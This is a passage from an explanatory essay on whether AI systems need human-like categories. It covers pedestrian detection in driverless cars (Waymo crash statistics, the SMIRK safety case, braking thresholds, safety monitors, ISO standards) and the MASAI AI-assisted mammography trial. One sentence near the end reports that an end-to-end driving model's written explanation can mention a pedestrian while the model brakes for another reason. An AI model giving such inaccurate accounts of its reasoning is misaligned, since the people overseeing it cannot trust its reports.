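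A car that cannot tell a child from a post can slow down for every post, tree and rubbish bin near the road, but it would then travel very slowly and might cause rear-end collisions. Its other option is to treat the child as stationary, as Uber's system did with objects it classed as "other".

A car can also break traffic law without hitting anything. A car that drives past someone waiting at a German pedestrian crossing avoids a collision but fails to let them cross. The Waymo cars that illegally passed school buses did not hit anyone either, as far as the company knew when it recalled the software. Who has priority depends on what someone or something is, which cannot be determined from distance and speed alone.

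The objection is still partly right, because the car does not need all the distinctions that people make. It could put children, wheelchair users and mannequins in a single class of "things that may move and must be allowed to cross". No human language has a word for this class, but a car that used it would treat all its members safely.

### People disagree about categories too

Human categories may also seem too inconsistent to serve as a standard. Cityscapes counts a wheelchair user as a rider, while California law counts the same person as a pedestrian, so a machine's categories cannot match both. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues acknowledge that even people who share a language may not have the same notion of love or democracy.

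Rane and colleagues reply that people need only enough agreement to understand each other. One person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, but they can still talk about apples. The practical goal of concept alignment, they therefore propose, is for communicating with an AI in ordinary language to work as well as communicating with a person. People also correct misunderstandings as they talk. A car usually has no time for that, so its developers have to settle doubtful cases in advance.

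In driving, people who disagree about what to call someone may still agree about how a car should behave. A labeller who calls a wheelchair user a rider and a lawyer who calls the same person a pedestrian both think that a car must not hit that person.

Medicine has harder cases, because doctors can disagree about both what to call a borderline lesion and how to treat it. There may then be no single human answer for a machine to match, but some answers are still wrong, such as classifying an obvious melanoma as harmless.

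Human concepts can also be mistaken. Rane and colleagues point out that "atom" comes from a Greek word for "indivisible" and "planet" from one for "wanderer". A program that groups tumours by how they respond to treatment might use a better category than doctors do, and forcing it to copy theirs would lose the improvement. But doctors can adopt a better category only if they can find out what it is and check that it works.

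### When different mistakes help

If a machine and a person make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 10 percent of cancers, and a clinic calls a patient back if either reports something. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent of cancers. If the program had the same categories as the radiologist and made the same mistakes, the clinic would still miss 10 percent.

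The calculation depends heavily on the two making their errors independently. If each misses 10% of cancers, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09 × κ, where κ is their error consistency on patients who have cancer.

| κ | Cancers that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.11 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.78 | 8% |
| 1 | 10% |

Misses can be correlated even if a radiologist and a program use entirely different features, because some cancers are hard for everyone. Suppose that 80 percent of cancers are easy and each reader misses 2 percent of them, while the other 20 percent are hard and each reader misses 42 percent of them. Each reader then misses 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both readers miss 3.6 percent of all cancers, more than three times the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent across all cancers.

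A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy patients and these mistakes are independent, the clinic calls back almost 10 percent of healthy patients. Pairing readers that make different mistakes therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms, unless someone reviews the cases on which the readers disagree.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence on whether such a combination works comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined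 whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening does not detect but doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table also includes figures from *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an announcement by Lund University, which ran the trial.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
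|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish a reduction. ecancer, a cancer news site, nevertheless describes the result as a 12 percent reduction.

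The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI support than without (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably have remained undiagnosed for at least two years without AI support. Finding them early may have helped some women and led others to be treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

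MASAI does not test the calculation for two independent readers, because the radiologists could see the program's marks. A mark can draw a radiologist's attention to a tumour they would have overlooked, but a missing mark may make them less suspicious. The benefit could have come from the program making different mistakes from the radiologists, from sending the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists, or from both.

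The control group shows that two human readers' misses can be far from independent. Together, the two radiologists missed 26.2 percent of cancers. If their misses had been independent, and if either radiologist's suspicion had been enough to call a woman back, each alone would have missed about half of all cancers. More likely, many of the missed cancers were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of screening, so no additional reader could have found them.

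The trial still supports the objection in one respect, because radiologists benefited from the program although nobody had shown that it recognises tumours by the same features as they do. But the program and the radiologists had the same target, cancer, and further examination could show whether a suspicious area was cancerous. The program had to share the radiologists' standard for what counts as cancer, but not their way of recognising it.

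Rane and colleagues likewise accept that unfamiliar behaviour can be valuable. They mention AlphaGo, a program that defeated one of the world's best Go players with a move the player said no human would have made. A bad move in Go loses a game at worst, and in MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram. But a driverless car usually acts before anyone can check its decision, so an error no person would make can do harm immediately.

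### Counting injuries instead

Perhaps a machine's categories do not matter as long as few people get hurt. On this view, regulators should count injuries and leave the categories to engineers.

The newest figures on pedestrians, which Waymo announced in September 2026, compare its driverless cars with human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo would expect 93 such crashes from human drivers over the same distance, so this is a reduction of 93 percent.

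Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police.

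Neither this correction nor chance could explain the whole difference. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89 percent. A count of 7 is compatible with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 crashes over this distance, or 85 to 97 percent below the corrected human figure. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets other researchers download the data.

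*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check conducted for the IIHS. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial collisions, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

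Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. The pedestrian crash rate was 76 percent lower than for human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 97 percent lower to 69 percent higher. The cyclist crash rate was 19 percent higher than for human drivers, based on three crashes. The independent evidence supports Waymo's claim of fewer crashes overall, but it is too limited to confirm the claim about pedestrians.

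Critics have raised several other doubts:

- **The human standard may be too low.** The headline of an article by Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it "way too low". The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it cannot calculate their crash rate.
- **The conditions are limited.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, either.
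- **Many of the cars are empty.** Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often the crashes of automated and human-driven cars injure someone. An empty car is no softer for the person it hits, however, so this matters much less for pedestrians.

Waymo's cars probably injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do in the same places. They may be safe partly because their category of pedestrian is close to the human one. The published figures do not measure how closely Waymo's categories match human ones, so the cars' safety record does not show that human categories are unnecessary.

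Cars can also injure few pedestrians overall and still be dangerous to a particular group. If wheelchair users made up 1 percent of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, human drivers would have injured about one wheelchair user over the distance that Waymo's cars covered. Even if the cars were no safer for wheelchair users than human drivers are, they would have had about a 40 percent chance of injuring none.

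A count of crashes also does not show what the software recognised. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after another car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's data do not cover that month or city. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a similar crash that injured someone in Phoenix would count the same as one where the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

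Injury counts are also unavailable when a company most needs them, before its cars carry passengers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. A new company would have to drive almost 9 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are safer than that. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies. Waymo faces the same problem after a major software update, because miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

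### How much agreement each decision needs

The objections weaken the general claim that machines must share human categories, but they affect some decisions more than others.

| Decision | What machines and people need to agree on | Where they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for an object in the car's path | Whether hitting it would do harm | What the object is |
| Predicting where someone will go | Differences that affect movement, such as whether the object can start walking | Names and legal classes |
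| Letting someone cross or stopping for a school bus | Everyone and everything that the rule covers, including rare cases | Distinctions that do not affect the rule |
| Marking suspicious areas for a radiologist | What counts as cancer | Which features indicate cancer and which cases are hard |
| Clearing a patient when no doctor reads the scan | What counts as disease and which misses would do the most harm | Which features indicate disease, if tests show that the program works for every important group of patients |
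| Inferring what someone wants | What that person knows and has overlooked | Whether the person is right |

Machine categories need to match human ones most closely where legal duties apply, because people decide what those duties cover. A biopsy can show that a program classified a tumour correctly when a doctor did not, but no measurement could justify a car excluding wheelchair users from a rule that includes them. A car may still treat more people and things as pedestrians than the law does, as long as the extra caution does not create other dangers.

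To infer what someone wants, a machine needs to account for that person's categories, but it need not share them. In the maze experiment, the simulated person believed the notches were solid. The better program kept its own accurate map and allowed for the possibility that the person had a different one. A car can likewise use its own classes to predict movement while keeping a separate record of who legally counts as a pedestrian.

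## Designing systems so that confusions do less harm

When a car misclassifies something, the harm depends on what the car does next. Engineers can therefore reduce the harm without making the classifier more accurate. The simplest way is to design the car not to act on the most likely class.

Suppose a detector gives an object in the road a probability p of being a person. As with the threshold for reporting a disease, the car should weigh a miss, which costs C_hit, against a false alarm, which costs C_brake. Braking is the better choice when p × C_hit exceeds (1 − p) × C_brake, which means:

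p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

If needless braking counts as 5 units of harm and hitting a person as 1,000, a car minimizes expected harm by braking whenever the probability of a person exceeds 5/1,005, or about 0.5 percent. A car that braked only when "person" was more likely than not would use a threshold of 50 percent, about 100 times as high.

### The price of caution

Suppose a car meets 10,000 unclear objects. Of these, 9,000 have a 0.1 percent probability of being a person, 900 have a 2 percent probability, and 100 have a 60 percent probability. On average, 87 of them are people. If braking always prevents a collision, the expected results are:

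| The car brakes when | Needless braking | People hit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" is the most likely class | 40 | 27 | 27,200 |
| The probability is above 0.5% | 922 | 9 | 13,610 |
| There is any object | 9,913 | 0 | 49,565 |

The 0.5 percent threshold halves the total harm, but the car brakes needlessly 23 times as often. It still hits nine people because, with the values used here, braking for the 9,000 objects rated least likely to be people would do more harm than good. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can raise C_hit; at 5,000, the car would brake for every object.

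The harm from each mistake also depends on the situation. With a lorry close behind, the harm from needless hard braking might be 100 instead of 5, which raises the threshold to about 9 percent. Slowing down gently does less harm than braking hard, so a car can start to slow at a very low probability and brake hard only if the probability rises. Uber's software in Tempe could not do this in an emergency, because it first suppressed braking for a full second.

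A low threshold requires calibrated scores. If the 900 objects with a 2 percent probability had received scores of 0.2 percent, the car would not have braked for them and would have hit another 18 people. The same error would not affect a car that acts on the most likely class, because both scores are far below 50 percent.

Checking such low scores takes a lot of data. If a team examines 2,000 objects with scores of about 0.5 percent and finds ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.92 percent. Scores can also be right on average but too low for one group, such as wheelchair users, so developers need to check calibration for each group.

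### Keeping several classes in play

A car usually has to distinguish more than two classes. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose a design based on the psychological theory that people combine fast, intuitive judgements with slow, deliberate ones. It works in three steps:

1. A network removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and similar conditions from the image.
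2. A fast classifier compares the result with typical examples and gives each class a probability.
3. If the answer is too uncertain and there is time, a slower program considers what else the object could be. It tests each idea with yes-or-no questions about the image, which other fast classifiers answer.

One of their examples is a person walking a bicycle. The fast classifier gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.55, "pedestrian" 0.40 and "car" 0.05. The person is a pedestrian, so choosing the most probable class would be a mistake. The classifier instead passes on a *credible set*, the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. At 95 percent, the set contains "cyclist" and "pedestrian". If the scores are calibrated and the car acts in a way that is safe for both, it will be safe at least 95 percent of the time.

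In Tempe, a set that contained "pedestrian" as well as "bicycle" would have kept open the possibility that the woman was crossing.

However, a credible set doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake would do. If "cyclist" had a probability of 0.96 and "pedestrian" 0.04, the 95 percent set would contain only "cyclist", although 4 percent is eight times the braking threshold in the earlier example. It would be safer to keep every class that is likely enough to matter, given the harm of mistaking it for another, such as a child for a dog. Larger sets make the car drive more cautiously, and as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge, there may be no action that is safe for every class in the set. Mori and colleagues found this to be common with legal categories.

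The slower check is meant for objects that look unusual. Salay and Czarnecki argue that something is a cyclist because of facts such as having wheels and carrying a rider who propels it, not because of how it looks. For the person walking a bicycle, the slower program could check whether anyone is sitting on the saddle. Flowers tied to a bicycle's frame might cause the fast classifier to make a mistake, but the slower program could recognise them as flowers and disregard them.

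They infer that a network trained only on images can never be perfectly accurate, however many examples it gets. This claim is too strong, because the slower program also gets its evidence from the image. Their argument about scale is better. A cyclist classifier would need to learn about flowers and everything else that might appear with a bicycle, while a reasoning program can use a separate classifier for each kind of object.

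The slower program runs only when the fast classifier is uncertain, so it does not catch confident mistakes. It is also too slow when someone suddenly steps into the road. Salay and Czarnecki did not build or test the design. They envisioned a slower program based on formal logic, but a current model that works with text and images could also do the check by generating and answering questions. Developers would have to verify that its answers depend on the image, which they did not always do in the medical tests.

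### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A classifier can be confidently wrong about an object unlike anything in its training data. Developers can add a *monitor*, a separate program that looks for such objects. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one in SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator.

SMIRK's monitor is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The developers trained it on the pictures they used for the pedestrian detector, so it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. This is meant to prevent braking for things such as traffic cones.

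On test pictures of objects within 50 metres, the monitor reduced false alarms from 178 to 21 but increased misses from 165 to 2,927. One figure, a male road worker, accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The training pictures showed only three human figures, all in casual or business clothes, so the monitor often rejected the road worker as unfamiliar. Many of these pictures are successive frames of the same encounter, so there were far fewer separate failures than misses. But once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently, so one wrong rejection is enough to prevent braking.

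Whether a car should ignore unfamiliar objects depends on whether it has a driver. Borg and colleagues reason that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do nothing about a sudden needless stop. A driverless car has no one to brake for a pedestrian it misses, so an unfamiliar object in its path is a reason to slow down.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system, using three averages over the situations the system may meet:

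- **Safety gain:** safety with the monitor minus safety without it
- **Residual hazard:** safety with perfect perception minus safety with the monitor
- **Availability cost:** how much less of its task the system completes because of the monitor

The safety gain can be negative, and probably would be if a driverless car used SMIRK's monitor in the same way, since the monitor prevented 157 false alarms but caused 2,762 misses. Guerin and colleagues also warn that a monitor may work well with one model but not with another.

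The monitor's performance also depends on how much of the image it receives. When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out odd objects, because the background filled most of the picture. Using only the area around the detected object worked better, but the results were still so unreliable at close range that they switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away.

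### Obstacles without a class

A car can also brake for an obstacle without classifying it. SMIRK's radar measures an object's distance and closing speed, and dividing the first by the second gives the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, which is about 78 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, SMIRK uses its camera to check whether the object is a pedestrian. A system that didn't classify objects would skip this check and brake for anything solid.

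Engineers can extend this idea to the car's whole surroundings with an *occupancy grid*, which divides the space into small cells and estimates whether each contains something and how that thing is moving. A wheelchair user fills some of the cells even if no class on the list fits.

In 13 of SMIRK's tests, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid was on a collision course with the car. SMIRK never braked for them, as its developers intended, while a class-free system should have braked every time. The better response depends on what the shapes represent. Hitting an empty cardboard box is harmless, but hitting a concrete block could kill the people in the car. Borg and colleagues leave such obstacles to other systems in the car. They gave all the shapes the same simplified radar signature, so the tests are weak evidence of how real radar would perform.

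Class-free detection also produces false alarms. Salay and Czarnecki mention exhaust fumes, which can register as solid on lidar on a cold day, although they are easy to identify with a camera. The car may therefore need some classification to decide what it can safely drive through. It can use both kinds of detection by braking for any obstacle in its path unless there is strong evidence that the obstacle is harmless. Failing to recognise a person would then not be enough to prevent braking.

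### Recognising people by their parts

People in wheelchairs and people lying in the road look different from people on foot, but their head, torso and arms are usually visible. A detector that looks for these parts might therefore find people whose overall shape is unfamiliar.

In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot tested how much an ordinary detector depends on each part of the body. They covered parts of pedestrians in drone footage and scored the detector on a 100-point scale.

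| Covered part | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5 |
| Head | 82.0 |
| Lower legs | 79.8 |
| Lower half of the body | 68.4 |
| Upper half of the body | 35.3 |

Heatmaps had suggested that the detector relied mainly on the legs, but covering the upper body with patches impaired detection far more than covering the legs did. The detector might therefore miss someone carrying a large box. However, the patches were plain rectangles, which may have disrupted detection in a way that a real obstruction would not.

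Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, built a detector that explicitly represents heads, torsos, arms and legs. The network turns each small area of the image into a list of numbers and compares that list with one it has learned for each body part. Training makes the lists for areas that show the same part more alike, and makes them less like the lists for other parts and the background. An engineer can then see which parts the network found in a box marked "pedestrian".

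The detection results were mixed. On computer-generated street scenes, one version of the detector had an average miss rate of 2.44 percent for clearly visible people nearby, compared with 2.71 percent for a similar network without the learned lists. With a different network for extracting features, the miss rate was higher with the lists (3.38 percent) than without them (3.24 percent).

The benefit was larger when Feifel trained the networks on generated scenes and tested them on real photographs. The miss rate fell from 11.74 to 9.98 percent, and further training on unlabelled photographs reduced it to 3.09 percent. With ordinary training on labelled photographs, it was only 0.24 percent.

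Feifel notes that the network does not assemble the parts into a person. It predicts the box separately, and simple rules check whether the box contains a body part. The parts make a detection easier to verify but do not fully explain it. The network can also find a head and two arms without reporting a pedestrian. Even a detector that did assemble people from parts would probably classify mannequins and posters as people. The experiments did not measure performance on wheelchair users or people lying down, so the main reason to expect a benefit for them remains untested.

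### Driving models without a list of classes

Many driving models of 2025 and 2026 are *end-to-end*, meaning that one network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla's Full Self-Driving broadly works this way. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, published in 2025, takes video from a car's cameras and produces a path and a written explanation. Neither system has to classify each object before deciding what to do.

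Developers train such models largely on recordings of human drivers. The loss measures how far the model's path is from the driver's. This removes the list of classes, which is one source of divergence between machine and human categories. Drivers stop for wheelchair users, so the model can learn to stop for them too, even if nobody has decided whether they are pedestrians.

But the model still divides possible scenes into those where it brakes and those where it does not, and this division can differ from the human one. If the car ahead usually brakes for pedestrians first, the model may learn to respond to brake lights and fail when the road ahead is empty. Rare cases also have little influence on training. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 recordings show a wheelchair user crossing, and the model's path is wrong by 5 metres in each. These errors add as much to the average squared error as being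 5 centimetres off in every recording.

The divergence is also harder to inspect in an end-to-end model, which may leave only the video and the chosen path, without the record of classes and predictions that investigators had for the Tempe crash. Developers can train another program to read classes from the network's internal activity, but as with race in X-rays, their success does not show that the model uses the information. A written explanation from the model does not show this either, because it can mention a pedestrian when the model is braking for another reason.

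Such a model may be no harder to test from outside. A developer can simulate the same crossing with an adult on foot, a wheelchair user and a person on the ground, and compare when the car starts to brake. This measures what matters for safety and avoids arguments about labels. But if the car brakes late for the wheelchair user, the developer cannot fix this by lowering a threshold for "person". The developer may need to train the model further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere, or add a separate obstacle detector that can override it.

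### What the standards ask about perception

Whatever the design, a manufacturer has to argue that it is safe. The car industry's established safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a detector that misses a wheelchair user may be working exactly as designed. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers such cases. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes that standard's subject as risks from limitations in perception, decision-making or specification. In Feifel's example of a limitation in perception, scattered specks of noise in a photograph made a leading detector miss a pedestrian directly in front of the car. A list of classes that leaves out wheelchair users would be a limitation in specification.

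Under ISO 21448, a company looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and changes the system if the risk is too high. It tests the system in known dangerous situations, searches for unknown ones, and estimates how likely the car is to meet any that remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI in cars, focusing on machine learning. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends basing safety requirements partly on a definition of the inputs the system may receive and on weaknesses discovered in use. ISO's August 2024 draft has separate chapters on data, testing and measures during operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) connects the specification with monitors for unfamiliar inputs.

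*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its AI components, such as a maximum miss rate. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Without that step, a company can show that its detector meets a target but not that the target is strict enough.

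### How the SMIRK safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies rarely publish theirs, but Borg and colleagues released the complete safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

Borg and colleagues start from the requirement that SMIRK brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. They divide this into finding pedestrians and rejecting unfamiliar objects, and set numerical targets. They then argue that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, that the trained network meets the targets on new pictures, and that it works as part of the whole system. Engineers who had not developed the network ran its final tests.

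All the data come from a simulator. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, which makes 4,928 in total. The developers used three figures for training, two for their own tests and three for the final tests.

| Target | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
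| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the target for false alarms only with the monitor, but the monitor made the other three results worse. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every target, but the last one is doubtful. Their written requirement allows at most 1 percent of sequences to have more than one miss, while their results use a limit of 3 percent. With the monitor, SMIRK meets only the 3 percent limit.

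SMIRK also missed the road worker more often than the average suggests. If the three figures in the final tests appeared about equally often within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the road worker in 8 to 9 percent of the pictures at that distance, above the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues checked children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK met the targets for them. With the monitor on, the road worker was a more serious problem than children were.

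In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked as soon as the radar predicted a collision, and it avoided hitting the pedestrian in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car avoided the road worker in all four drives that included him, so misses in single pictures do not always lead to a collision.

The 93 percent target comes from an example in the AMLAS guidelines. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes that step.

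The safety case covers only clear days on rural roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, and it warns against using SMIRK in a real car. SMIRK is also not designed to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road, so it could miss all of them and still meet every target. An assessor who wants to know what happens to these people has to question the requirements, because better test results would not show it.
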